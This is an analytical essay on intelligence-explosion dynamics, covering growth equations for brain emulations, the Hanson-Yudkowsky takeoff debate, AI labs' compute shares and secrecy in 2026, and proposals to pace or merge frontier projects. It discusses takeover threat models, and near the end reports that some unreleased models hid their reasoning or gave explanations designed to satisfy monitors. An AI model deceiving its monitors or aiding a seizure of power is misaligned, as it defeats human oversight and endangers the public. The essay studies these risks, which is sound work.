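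t* = s₀^(1−p) / ((p − 1) × h × k)

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware to run 1,000 ems. These ems would need ten years to repeat all the research done so far, so the runaway comes at t* = 10/(p − 1) years. If p is 2, t* is ten years. Knowledge doubles in the first five years, again in the next two and a half, and again in the 15 months after that. If p is 1.2, t* is 50 years.

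The table shows how long the project needs before its hardware can run 1,000 times as many ems as at the start.

| p | Successive doublings | Hardware for 1,000 ems | Hardware for 10,000 ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slower | 20,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 0.8 | slower | 231 years | 23 years |
| 1 | steady | 69 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | faster | 34 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | faster | 9.7 years | 1 year |

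Nobody expects the stock to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that even in theory this would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. But training a new AI model or testing a new em takes some minimum time. If that is a month, the project gets at most 12 rounds a year, and each can bring only a finite improvement. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord thinks it plausible that the growth rate would rise as machines took over the research, stay high for a time, and then fall as the technology neared some limit.

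### What ten times the hardware changes

In every row of the table, ten times the hardware cuts the time to a tenth. The equation multiplies h by time, so extra hardware makes the same events happen sooner. It has no effect on p, which decides whether growth speeds up or slows down. The economists' version of the equation has the same property. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

where A is the efficiency of AI, C is compute, δ is a constant, λ is the parallelisation exponent and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, whatever the value of C.

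Shulman made the stronger claim that steady doubling would need a different e(s) for each amount of hardware. He wrote that self-improvement would "slow to a crawl" with much less hardware and explode immediately with ten times as much. If e follows a power law, this is only loosely true. With ten times the hardware, a project that doubled its knowledge every two years would double it about every ten weeks, which might look like an explosion from outside but is still steady growth.

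The claim is more accurate if humans do some of the research. Suppose 1,000 humans work alongside the ems. Better em software makes only the ems more productive, so growth accelerates only if p times the ems' share of the research is above 1. If p is 1.5, this product is 0.75 with 1,000 ems, so growth slows, and 1.36 with 10,000 ems, so growth accelerates. This fits Shulman's remark that diminishing returns may use up each gain when the hardware base is small. But the smaller project still becomes more efficient, and after about 2.4 years its ems do two-thirds of the research. Its growth then starts to accelerate too, so more hardware only makes the acceleration start sooner.

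Running costs can make hardware decisive. Suppose a fraction d of the project's knowledge goes out of date each year:

ds/dt = h × k × s^p − d × s

The example project adds 1,000 researcher-years to a stock of 10,000 in its first year. If it also loses a tenth of the stock that year, the stock stays the same size. With half the hardware, the stock shrinks. With ten times the hardware, it initially grows by 90% a year, and if p is above 1, growth then runs away. This is the situation Shulman described. Ord's positivity condition is the general requirement that growth stay above zero at every level on the way up.

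Fixed overheads have a similar effect. A project that needs 900 ems for maintenance and administration has 100 left for research if it can run 1,000 ems, and 9,100 if it can run 10,000. Costs that rise in proportion to hardware, such as electricity, create no threshold. Fixed overheads would probably be a small share of a project with millions of ems, so this threshold seems most likely to matter to small projects.

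### One pool or several projects

Now suppose M projects divide the hardware equally. If they share nothing, each has h/M and everything takes M times as long. If they share every result immediately and avoid repeating each other's work, they progress almost as fast as a single pooled project.

Dividing the hardware slows research less when extra researchers bring diminishing returns. If λ is 0.5, each of four isolated projects has a quarter of the pool's researchers but works at half its speed. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, the pool is 2.3 times as fast as each project. But λ applies to the number of researchers, not their speed. If the pool could use its extra compute to run only as many researchers as an isolated project has, but four times as fast, it would progress four times as fast as that project, unless experiments limited its speed.

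Sharing can also be one-sided. Suppose every project publishes its results except the largest, which reads everything and publishes nothing. The largest project can use the whole world's research, while the others have only their own. If λ is 1 and all start with the same knowledge, the gap in speed depends on the secretive project's share of the compute:

| Secretive project's share of compute | Its initial speed, relative to the others |
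|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Secrecy therefore helps a small project very little, but it could give a dominant one a large lead. A local takeoff is much more likely if one project both has most of the compute and can keep its results secret.

A project can also gain a lead by starting early. Suppose two isolated projects have the hardware of the first example and one starts a year before the other. When the second begins, the first has 10 or 11% more knowledge, whatever the value of p. If p is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 7% by the leader's tenth year and 2% by its hundredth. If p is 1, the gap stays the same. If p is 2, the leader has twice as much knowledge as its rival after nine years and 11 times as much after 9.9 years.

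### Compounding gains or leaking ones

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about both conditions. Yudkowsky expects improvements to compound inside the system that makes them, while Hanson expects many small improvements that are made in many places and spread through trade, imitation and leaks.

In *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff), Hanson (2008) describes how he thinks a race to build brain emulations, or ems, would go. Most projects fail within a decade. When one succeeds, the news attracts huge investment, and the leader can't be much more than a year ahead because there are not many ways to emulate a brain. The leader then tries many ways to simplify the em, checking each time that it stays sane. Hanson expects these simplifications to cut costs by several orders of magnitude, quickly at first and then with increasing difficulty. A few cuts come from key insights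 and most from small improvements.

In Hanson's scenario, some project starts selling ems once they cost well below a profession's wages, because the revenue is too tempting to refuse. That project may not be the one that made the first em, and another may be the first to make ems really cheap. Success depends on insight, thousands of details, and suppliers, distributors and regulators. The winner might make trillions of dollars, or its country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but Hanson doesn't expect the winner to take over.

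He bases this on how innovations have spread in the past. He argues that humans got far ahead of other animals because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had learned. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Knowledge would also leak from em projects, since their staff, suppliers and customers would all know something useful.

Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project partly because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. He argued that a staff copied from a few people who believed in the project would have less reason to leak. Hanson doubted this, because twins fight and ideological movements split. He also thought a profit-seeking project would scan the people who could earn the most, and that they were unlikely to be fanatically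 loyal.

Hanson is probably right that the design would leak eventually. But if it stayed secret for three months, a staff of kilo-ems would have 250 years of their own time to use it. The first ems may run much more slowly, and then a lead of a few months would help much less.

### Whose researchers are cheaper

The two also disagreed about whether having the cheapest ems helps a project make still cheaper ones. In the comments on Shulman's post, Yudkowsky argued that the leader gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that a firm that uses an em in its own laboratory gives up the rent customers would have paid for it, so the em's true cost is its market price, which rivals can pay too.

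Suppose an em costs the leader $20,000 a year to run and customers pay $150,000 to rent one. Hanson is right if the leader can rent out as many as it likes at that price, but by his own argument about wages, a large supply of ems lowers the price. A monopoly leader would stop renting out more ems once one more added only $20,000 to its income. Beyond that point, using another em in its own laboratory costs it $20,000, while rivals still pay the full rent. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore correct while one firm controls the design. Once several firms sell ems, the advantage disappears because they all pay close to the cost of the hardware.

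The leader might also refuse to rent out its ems. Shulman thought that the leader would lose control of the design if it sold the technology, because nobody could enforce its property rights. Even a firm that cared only about profit might therefore prefer to improve its ems in private first. How long it could wait would depend on how close its rivals were.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and concluded that most takeoffs would be slow enough for outsiders to invest in them. He said that anyone who predicts a sudden one needs specific reasons to expect an exception.

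### Hanson's case in *The Age of Em*

Hanson returned to the subject in a book passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He describes a scenario in which a small team's AI starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, finds a powerful new design, and within days to months becomes better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined. He compares this to a comic book plot and lists fifteen reasons to think it unlikely.

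Several items on the list are arguments that no single design idea is likely to matter so much. One is that over 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level architecture had only a modest effect on its performance. Another is that brains resemble cities and ecosystems, in which many well-adapted details matter more than the overall plan. Epoch AI later found that a handful of innovations may account for much of the gain in training efficiency, which weakens these arguments. Those innovations help more at larger scales, which also seems to support another item, that better algorithms depend on better hardware.

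Hanson also argues that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, nor most economic progress from basic research. This is a good reply to the story of a lone AI in a laboratory, but a weaker one to Shulman's scenario, in which the leading project has millions of ems and could make thousands of small improvements itself. If progress consists of many small steps, a project with half the world's researchers should find about half of them.

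The comparison with other primates could support either man's view. Hanson thinks humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture, which may have a threshold, so a small change in the brain was enough. If he is right, that removes one reason to believe in a single powerful design for intelligence, but it also means that a modest change once had enormous effects. If only one project's ems could directly share what they learned, they might cross a similar threshold.

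One reader complained that Hanson's sources are much weaker than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed. The list is more useful as objections to the idea that a tiny project could overtake the world than as proof that a large one couldn't.

### Superintelligence without a leading mind

A takeoff could also occur in a network of specialised systems. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one general agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that human-level general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone.

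In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. The fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Agents could also hire each other, or pay humans to do narrow jobs that the agents can't.

The argument is mainly economic. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers make specialized models to meet the demand. As common standards make it easier for agents to find and pay each other, the network can do more. Its abilities could increase suddenly if somebody introduced a better system for assigning tasks, even if no agent changed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice, because there is no single model to test.

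However, a network that is cheaper for ordinary business may not be faster at research. Kim and colleagues found little benefit from teams of different models. Individual agents are also improving quickly. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, showing that the length of task leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, three hours would become about 20 hours in a year. A patchwork might reach general intelligence first but stay ahead of the best single agent only briefly.

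A distributed takeoff can also happen through the wider economy. Better AI can design better chips, and the income from AI can pay for more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production, the loop it considers most likely to work, is also the hardest to keep inside one project because it involves a long chain of suppliers.

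The loops that depend on hardware are slower, though. Ord estimates that one cycle could take months if AI improves how models are trained, and decades if it designs a successor to today's chip-making machines. The software loop could therefore give one project a large lead before the hardware loops had much effect.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how feedback loops reinforce each other. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. In the model, research in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research, so part of the acceleration comes from outside the AI project.

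### How strong the feedback is

Economists have tried to measure p for AI software, usually under the name r. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli compares several results:

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cost of running AI models, with training data as a check | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
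| Computer vision, adjusted for other factors | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so the data can't settle whether software progress would speed up by itself.

The adjusted estimate, from Davidson and Houlden, depends heavily on judgement. They start from 1.4 in computer vision. They double it because a more efficient training method also yields more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. They reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines to find new methods on. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030. A modest change to any of these steps could move the result below 1.

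Tadepalli argues that AI must also pass a second test, which is to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold up everything else. His central estimate is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and the threshold is again 1. AI passes both tests in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Ems would pass the second test from the start, since an em can do any mental task that its original could. Only efficiency would then matter, and it is above the threshold in 56% of the simulations. But Tadepalli's data come from AI models, and efficiency gains may be easier or harder to find in a simulated brain.

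Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it is rising.

Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it might not stay above it for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of a system. Suppose half the cost of running an em is calculation and half is moving data. A project that knows how to reduce only the calculation cost can never cut the total by more than half.

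An r just above 1 also has a small effect. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limits, so if r starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating after a sixth of the possible doublings. The initial boost from automated researchers matters more. Davidson and Houlden put it at about eight times the recent pace of software progress, and if it is twice as large, the whole process runs twice as fast, as in Shulman's equation. They think there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

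Values of p this close to 1 would not quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. In the earlier example with a p of 1.2, the leader's advantage grows from 10% to only 61% by the time its knowledge has increased about 3,000-fold. But a head start of a given length gives a larger advantage when the leader has more hardware during it, even if the feedback is weak. If both projects had ten times the hardware and one still started a year earlier, the leader would have three times its rival's knowledge when the rival began.

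### From cheaper ems to better minds

In Shulman's equation, e counts researchers, so even runaway growth might produce only an enormous number of researchers of ordinary intelligence. Ord makes the same point about recent economic models, which he thinks describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. To reach superintelligence, some of the researchers in Shulman's equation have to design a more intelligent mind.

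Ems could build an AI from scratch. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine an em that spends 100 subjective years studying AI in eight hours, then splits into a million copies that each think 1,000 times as fast as a human. In one month the copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work, and Shulman found it hard to believe that they would fail. They would need as much hardware as a billion ordinary ems. Hanson had written in his post that finding ways to expand and reorganise minds would be very hard, though a rich em economy might manage it. He left Shulman's question for later posts because his scenario assumed ems without any other form of machine intelligence.

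Otherwise they could improve the ems themselves. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make ems a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane would understand them well enough to upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first ems would probably include far more biological detail than they needed, and that the savings would come from removing it. At least the first savings could work this way, since skipping idle synapses, as in the LessWrong memo's estimate, requires no theory of how people think.

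Selection doesn't require one either. A project could apply Shulman's rounds of copying and testing to random changes in an em's brain. Breeders improved crops and animals this way long before anyone understood genes. Almost any random change to a brain might do harm, though. Brains do tolerate a lot of change, and some people function well after losing an entire hemisphere, but nobody knows how often a random change would make a brain cleverer.

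Suppose one change in 1,000 makes an em 1% better at research, and an em's results vary by about 10% from one attempt to the next. To tell that gain from luck among 1,000 candidates, the project needs about 3,200 trials of each. If a trial is a month's work, the whole test takes about 267,000 years of em time. A million ems could do this nearly four times a year, and so become about 4% better each year. The project could save much of this effort by dropping obviously damaged copies after a day, and cleverer ems might learn to guess which changes are worth testing.

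This work suits a large group with a single purpose, because the 3,200 trials don't depend on each other. The results are also easier to combine than memories are, because each successful change is an edit to the em's software. The project can make ten of these edits to one em, although it then has to test whether they work together.

Speed matters because each round starts from the winner of the last and each test takes subjective time. A quick set of puzzles would select good puzzle-solvers, but to find out whether an em can do original research and stay sane, the project might have to watch it for five subjective years. At a speedup of 1,000, that takes less than two days. If the hardware can't run ems that fast, the number of rounds limits progress, however many copies the project can run.

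The ems' values may change along with their abilities. An altered em might score higher on a test of research results because it is more ambitious or less honest. One round of alteration and testing might make little difference, but fifty could produce a mind with goals that the original would have rejected. The choice of volunteer could make this worse, because most altered copies would be worse off than the original, and only someone untroubled by making thousands of damaged copies of himself would agree to take part. Such a person may not be especially careful about the rest of the process.

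A cautious project could leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved ems could look for changes in their own values and correct the method. Unaltered ems running at the same speed could watch the tests as they happened. The project could also stop once its ems were slightly cleverer than any human and ask them to design an AI whose goals the project could check. These precautions take time. A single pooled project could take that time, but if four rival projects could all run the same search, the least careful would probably finish first.

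## Who would concentrate compute, and why

An owner who uses compute to search for better minds gives up the revenue it could have earned from customers in the meantime. Hanson thought the revenue from selling ems (brain emulations) "would likely be irresistible", even at the risk of leaks. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman instead expected a leading project to try to improve its own software explosively.

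### Selling work or doing research

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an em's hardware costs $40,000, running the em costs $20,000 a year, and customers pay $150,000 a year for its work. Each em then earns a yearly profit of $130,000, enough to buy hardware for 3.25 more. A project that rents out all its ems for a year ends up with 4.25 times as many. To match that growth through research, it would have to cut the compute each em needs to less than a quarter of the original amount within the year.

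Whether it can do that depends on how many ems it has. Take a project that starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, and assume that efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge (p = 1 in Shulman's growth equation). For N ems, one year gives:

Selling multiplies the workforce by: 1 + profit ÷ hardware price

Research multiplies it by: 2.72^(N ÷ 10,000)

A thousand ems doing research gain 11% in the year, while 10,000 gain 170%. The table shows how many ems the project needs before research does as well as selling.

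| Yearly rent for one em | Workforce after a year of selling | Ems needed for research to match it |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 4.25 times as large | 14,500 |
| $60,000 | 2 times as large | 6,900 |
| $24,000 | 1.1 times as large | 950 |

So Hanson is probably right about a small leader and Shulman about a large one, because as a project grows, its research gets faster but each extra em it rents out brings in less. The figures favor research by assuming that extra researchers never get in each other's way. Unlike chips, discoveries can also leak to rivals. On the other hand, the figures favor renting out ems by assuming the project can spend its profits on chips straight away, which may not be possible if every chip factory is fully booked.

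The project could also rent out some ems and use the rest for research. At a rent of $150,000, the income from two ems covers the running costs of 15, leaving the other 13 free for research. Even if a leader finds the revenue irresistible, it may need only a small part of its compute to earn it.

### Shulman's three routes to hardware

Shulman thought a government could give a project a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems at human speed. He assumed that ems would already cost less than well-paid people, so each would need far fewer chips than the LessWrong memo's 20,000. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, an em would need about one H100, which can do nearly twice that many low-precision operations according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could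 run about 20 million ems.

He also expected governments to use national security laws to take the technology from any private firm that had it. Recent dealings between the United States and its AI companies suggest that a government may not need to. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reported that the government later asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A government that can choose between suppliers has little reason to seize one. It would have a much stronger reason if only one company had working ems, which is the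 case Shulman had in mind.

In Shulman's account, a firm that somehow stayed free could earn the money for hardware without revealing that it had ems. Fast ems could write extraordinarily good books, music and computer games and sell them through an existing company's website. They could also staff phone sex lines. The ems' data would stay on the firm's own machines, so customers couldn't steal it.

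This could work at the beginning, but it would be hard to hide for long. A million ems at $20,000 each cost $20 billion a year to run. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized compute bill in the first half of 2026, and a company earning that much from anonymous novels would attract attention. AI companies have grown by selling their work openly, and their governments haven't expropriated them. They have also had money from investors, which Shulman left out. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by June 2026 and still held nearly $132 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog post about the company's IPO filing.

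Shulman's last route is a secret deal with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms. The project would contact them anonymously and demonstrate its AI by writing a long, original text on any subject the moment they asked. Then it would persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Any language model can now pass that test, so passing it would no longer prove anything. It would also be difficult to divert a large data centre without the staff or customers noticing.

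But he was right that few people would need to agree. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google and Meta together owned about a third. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. An owner could therefore concentrate compute by no longer renting it out, as far as its contracts allow.

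SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has so far rented out compute instead of keeping it all for its own AI. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that owners find revenue hard to refuse, even from a direct competitor. However, SpaceXAI could still reclaim the compute, because after the first few months of 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

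### Who would volunteer

A project that concentrates compute in ems needs somebody to copy. Early scans will probably destroy the brain and may fail, so the first volunteers will likely be people who accept high risks. A project that alters its ems also needs someone who can accept damaged copies of themselves, and one that works like Shulman's superorganisms needs someone who doesn't regard the deletion of a copy as a death.

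Few people would meet all three conditions, but the project needs only one person who does. If the world has 100,000 suitable researchers and one in 10,000 is willing, the project has ten candidates. Widespread refusal therefore wouldn't stop it, but would make the person it copies more unusual, and every member of the staff would share that person's attitude to risk.

Some of the people willing to be scanned may still be careful, because people who are keen on brain emulation often worry about the safety of advanced AI too. A project could also scan people whose brains were frozen after death. They would have less to lose from a failed scan, and the project could choose the most cautious of them. A project with no rivals would have time to be this selective, but one in a race might take the first able person who agreed.

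Many people would want to run as unaltered ems so that they remain themselves. They could still use extra compute to make copies or think faster, since neither changes who they are in the way that rewiring a brain might. But if altered minds turned out to be much better at research, unaltered ones would fall behind unless they had far more hardware or a way to enforce limits.

Groups that fear a single winner have a stronger position, at least while they hold most of the compute. If a leader with 30% of it refuses to share, and everyone else pools their results and keeps them from the leader, the coalition has 2.3 times the leader's compute. Its members could also refuse to sell the leader chips. But each member would gain by supplying the leader while the others held out, as SpaceXAI's rental to a competitor suggests.

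### Who has the AI compute now

In 2026, the projects that might concentrate compute are AI companies rather than owners of ems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest were using at the end of 2025. The shares below divide those figures by Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips working worldwide, equivalent to about 16 million H100s.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Share of the world's working AI compute |
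|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

None of these five has close to the share of compute that would make secrecy decisive. Even if only these five matter for AI research, OpenAI has 28% of their combined compute, and keeping its results secret would make it only 1.4 times as fast as the others.

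Compute might become much more concentrated within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share of the world's compute starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as a forecast, because the two companies' growth would slow once they were using most of the chips that factories could make. If they split the 80% equally and only one of them kept its results secret, that company would have an advantage of about 1.7 times.

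### How laboratories divide it

The same companies choose every day between using their chips to serve customers and using them for research. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reports that Anthropic used most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier to serve customers and some of them for training in the evenings. It paused the training during the day, when demand rose.

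The next table gives estimates of how two companies divided their compute.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

The 2024 row comes from press reports collected by Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's spending at $4 billion on training and research and $1.8 billion on running models. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI puts the same two figures at $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion. The 2026 row is the best documented because it uses Anthropic's own filing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free access to Claude makes up at most the remaining 7%.

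Anthropic gave up a great deal of revenue to use compute for research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion. Each dollar spent on serving brought in $6.84, or about $4.50 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The company also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have sold some of what it used for research. These figures are averages, and selling a lot more would have lowered the price. Still, a company that cared only about this year's income would probably have served more customers.

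That looks like what Shulman predicted, but the motive is partly the one Hanson described. Customers pay these prices because the models are among the best available, and a company that stopped doing research would soon lose them. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which the company calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Revenue and reinvestment support each other, because research keeps prices high and investors pay for chips in the expectation of future sales.

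More money doesn't buy chips immediately, either. Anthropic bought the capacity it used in 2026 about 12 to 18 months ahead, and capacity bought at short notice typically costs more. This delay favours research over selling. An extra dollar of revenue in June buys few chips before the following summer, while a better method lets the company get more out of every chip it already has.

None of these figures measures how much compute goes into the feedback loop. The research share includes training new models, testing ideas and running Claude for the company's staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its successor without people.

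### Models that stay inside the company

A company might also keep its best model for itself. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release.

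By November the question had turned to safety. Citing more than two dozen sources, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest models were safe to release. Some of these models hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise under which companies would offer the models only for business, scientific and mathematical uses.

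Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it. It also produces the situation Shulman described, in which the strongest models work only on the developer's own projects and outsiders can't judge how far ahead the developer is. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. That seems right, since a model that deceives its monitors may do more harm by helping to train its successor, which could inherit its flaws, than by answering customers' questions.

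### A wait before the next round

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting this kind of reinvestment by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. He announced that Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Earlier that month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

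A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. The table shows how many rounds of improvement fit into a year if there is a wait before each new model can help develop the next.

| Time to develop a model | No wait | 14 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| One month | 12 | 8.3 | 3.5 |

At present speeds, the 14-day rule changes little. If AI researchers could design and train a successor in a month, a wait of 75 days would cut the number of rounds by about 70%. The effect would be smaller in practice because older models could keep working during the wait. The rule would also affect the choice between selling and research, since a new model could serve paying customers during those weeks but couldn't yet work on its successor.

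The essay *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original date for training its next model and only Anthropic will know when training starts. Work on safety and security is exempt from the 14-day rule, and the company decides what counts as safety work. This is a serious weakness, because much of what makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.

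Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside each company with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies, to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators everything staff can see. The secrecy that lets a leading company stay ahead therefore also makes it harder to check whether it keeps its promises.

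Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first argument depends on others continuing to build it during a pause, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

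### One project or several

If racing is the main danger, governments could merge the leading projects into a single national or allied one. The merged project would have no domestic rival to beat, so it could wait a long time between rounds. It could also pool compute and results, and guard one set of secrets instead of five.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose four projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one does so is about 19%. Merging them into a single project would reduce that to 5%, or perhaps lower if it used the extra time well. On these figures, the merger is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 14 percentage points to the risk that somebody misuses the AI.

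That risk could be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers, alongside a takeover by AI itself. A person who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. With enough loyal AI systems or ems, the same person could do without them. A staff copied from one devoted volunteer would make this easier still, because no one on it would have a different conscience.

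Forethought proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Rivals with similar abilities could then detect an attempt to seize power and resist it. A single project would remove that check, and ordinary institutions might be too slow to replace it. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the four years between elections would bring as much change as 40 years did before. In the same paper, Forethought calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that rate.

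Defenders of a single project can reply that several projects do not necessarily check each other. One may pull ahead anyway, and a company's leaders can also be a small group. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so its public shareholders could not easily overrule them. A government project would at least answer to courts and a legislature. That is a good argument where those institutions are strong, but controlling such a project would help a leader weaken them.

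Merging the Western projects wouldn't end the race with China either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". A merger might even intensify that race, because China could see one large American project as an attempt to win outright.

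Amodei's September plan falls between one project and an open race. Companies in democracies would stay separate but agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would later seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he concedes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The plan's main advantage over a merger is that it would keep several centres of power. But each company would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so enforcing it would require inspectors who could see how every member used its compute.

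A single project could also divide power internally. For example, several governments could each hold a veto over new training runs and appoint their own inspectors. If the project used ems, its staff could include copies of people from opposing parties, much as Shulman suggested joint inspection teams for rival superorganisms. The partners would have to agree on these arrangements before the project succeeded, because whoever controlled a working superintelligence would have little need to negotiate.
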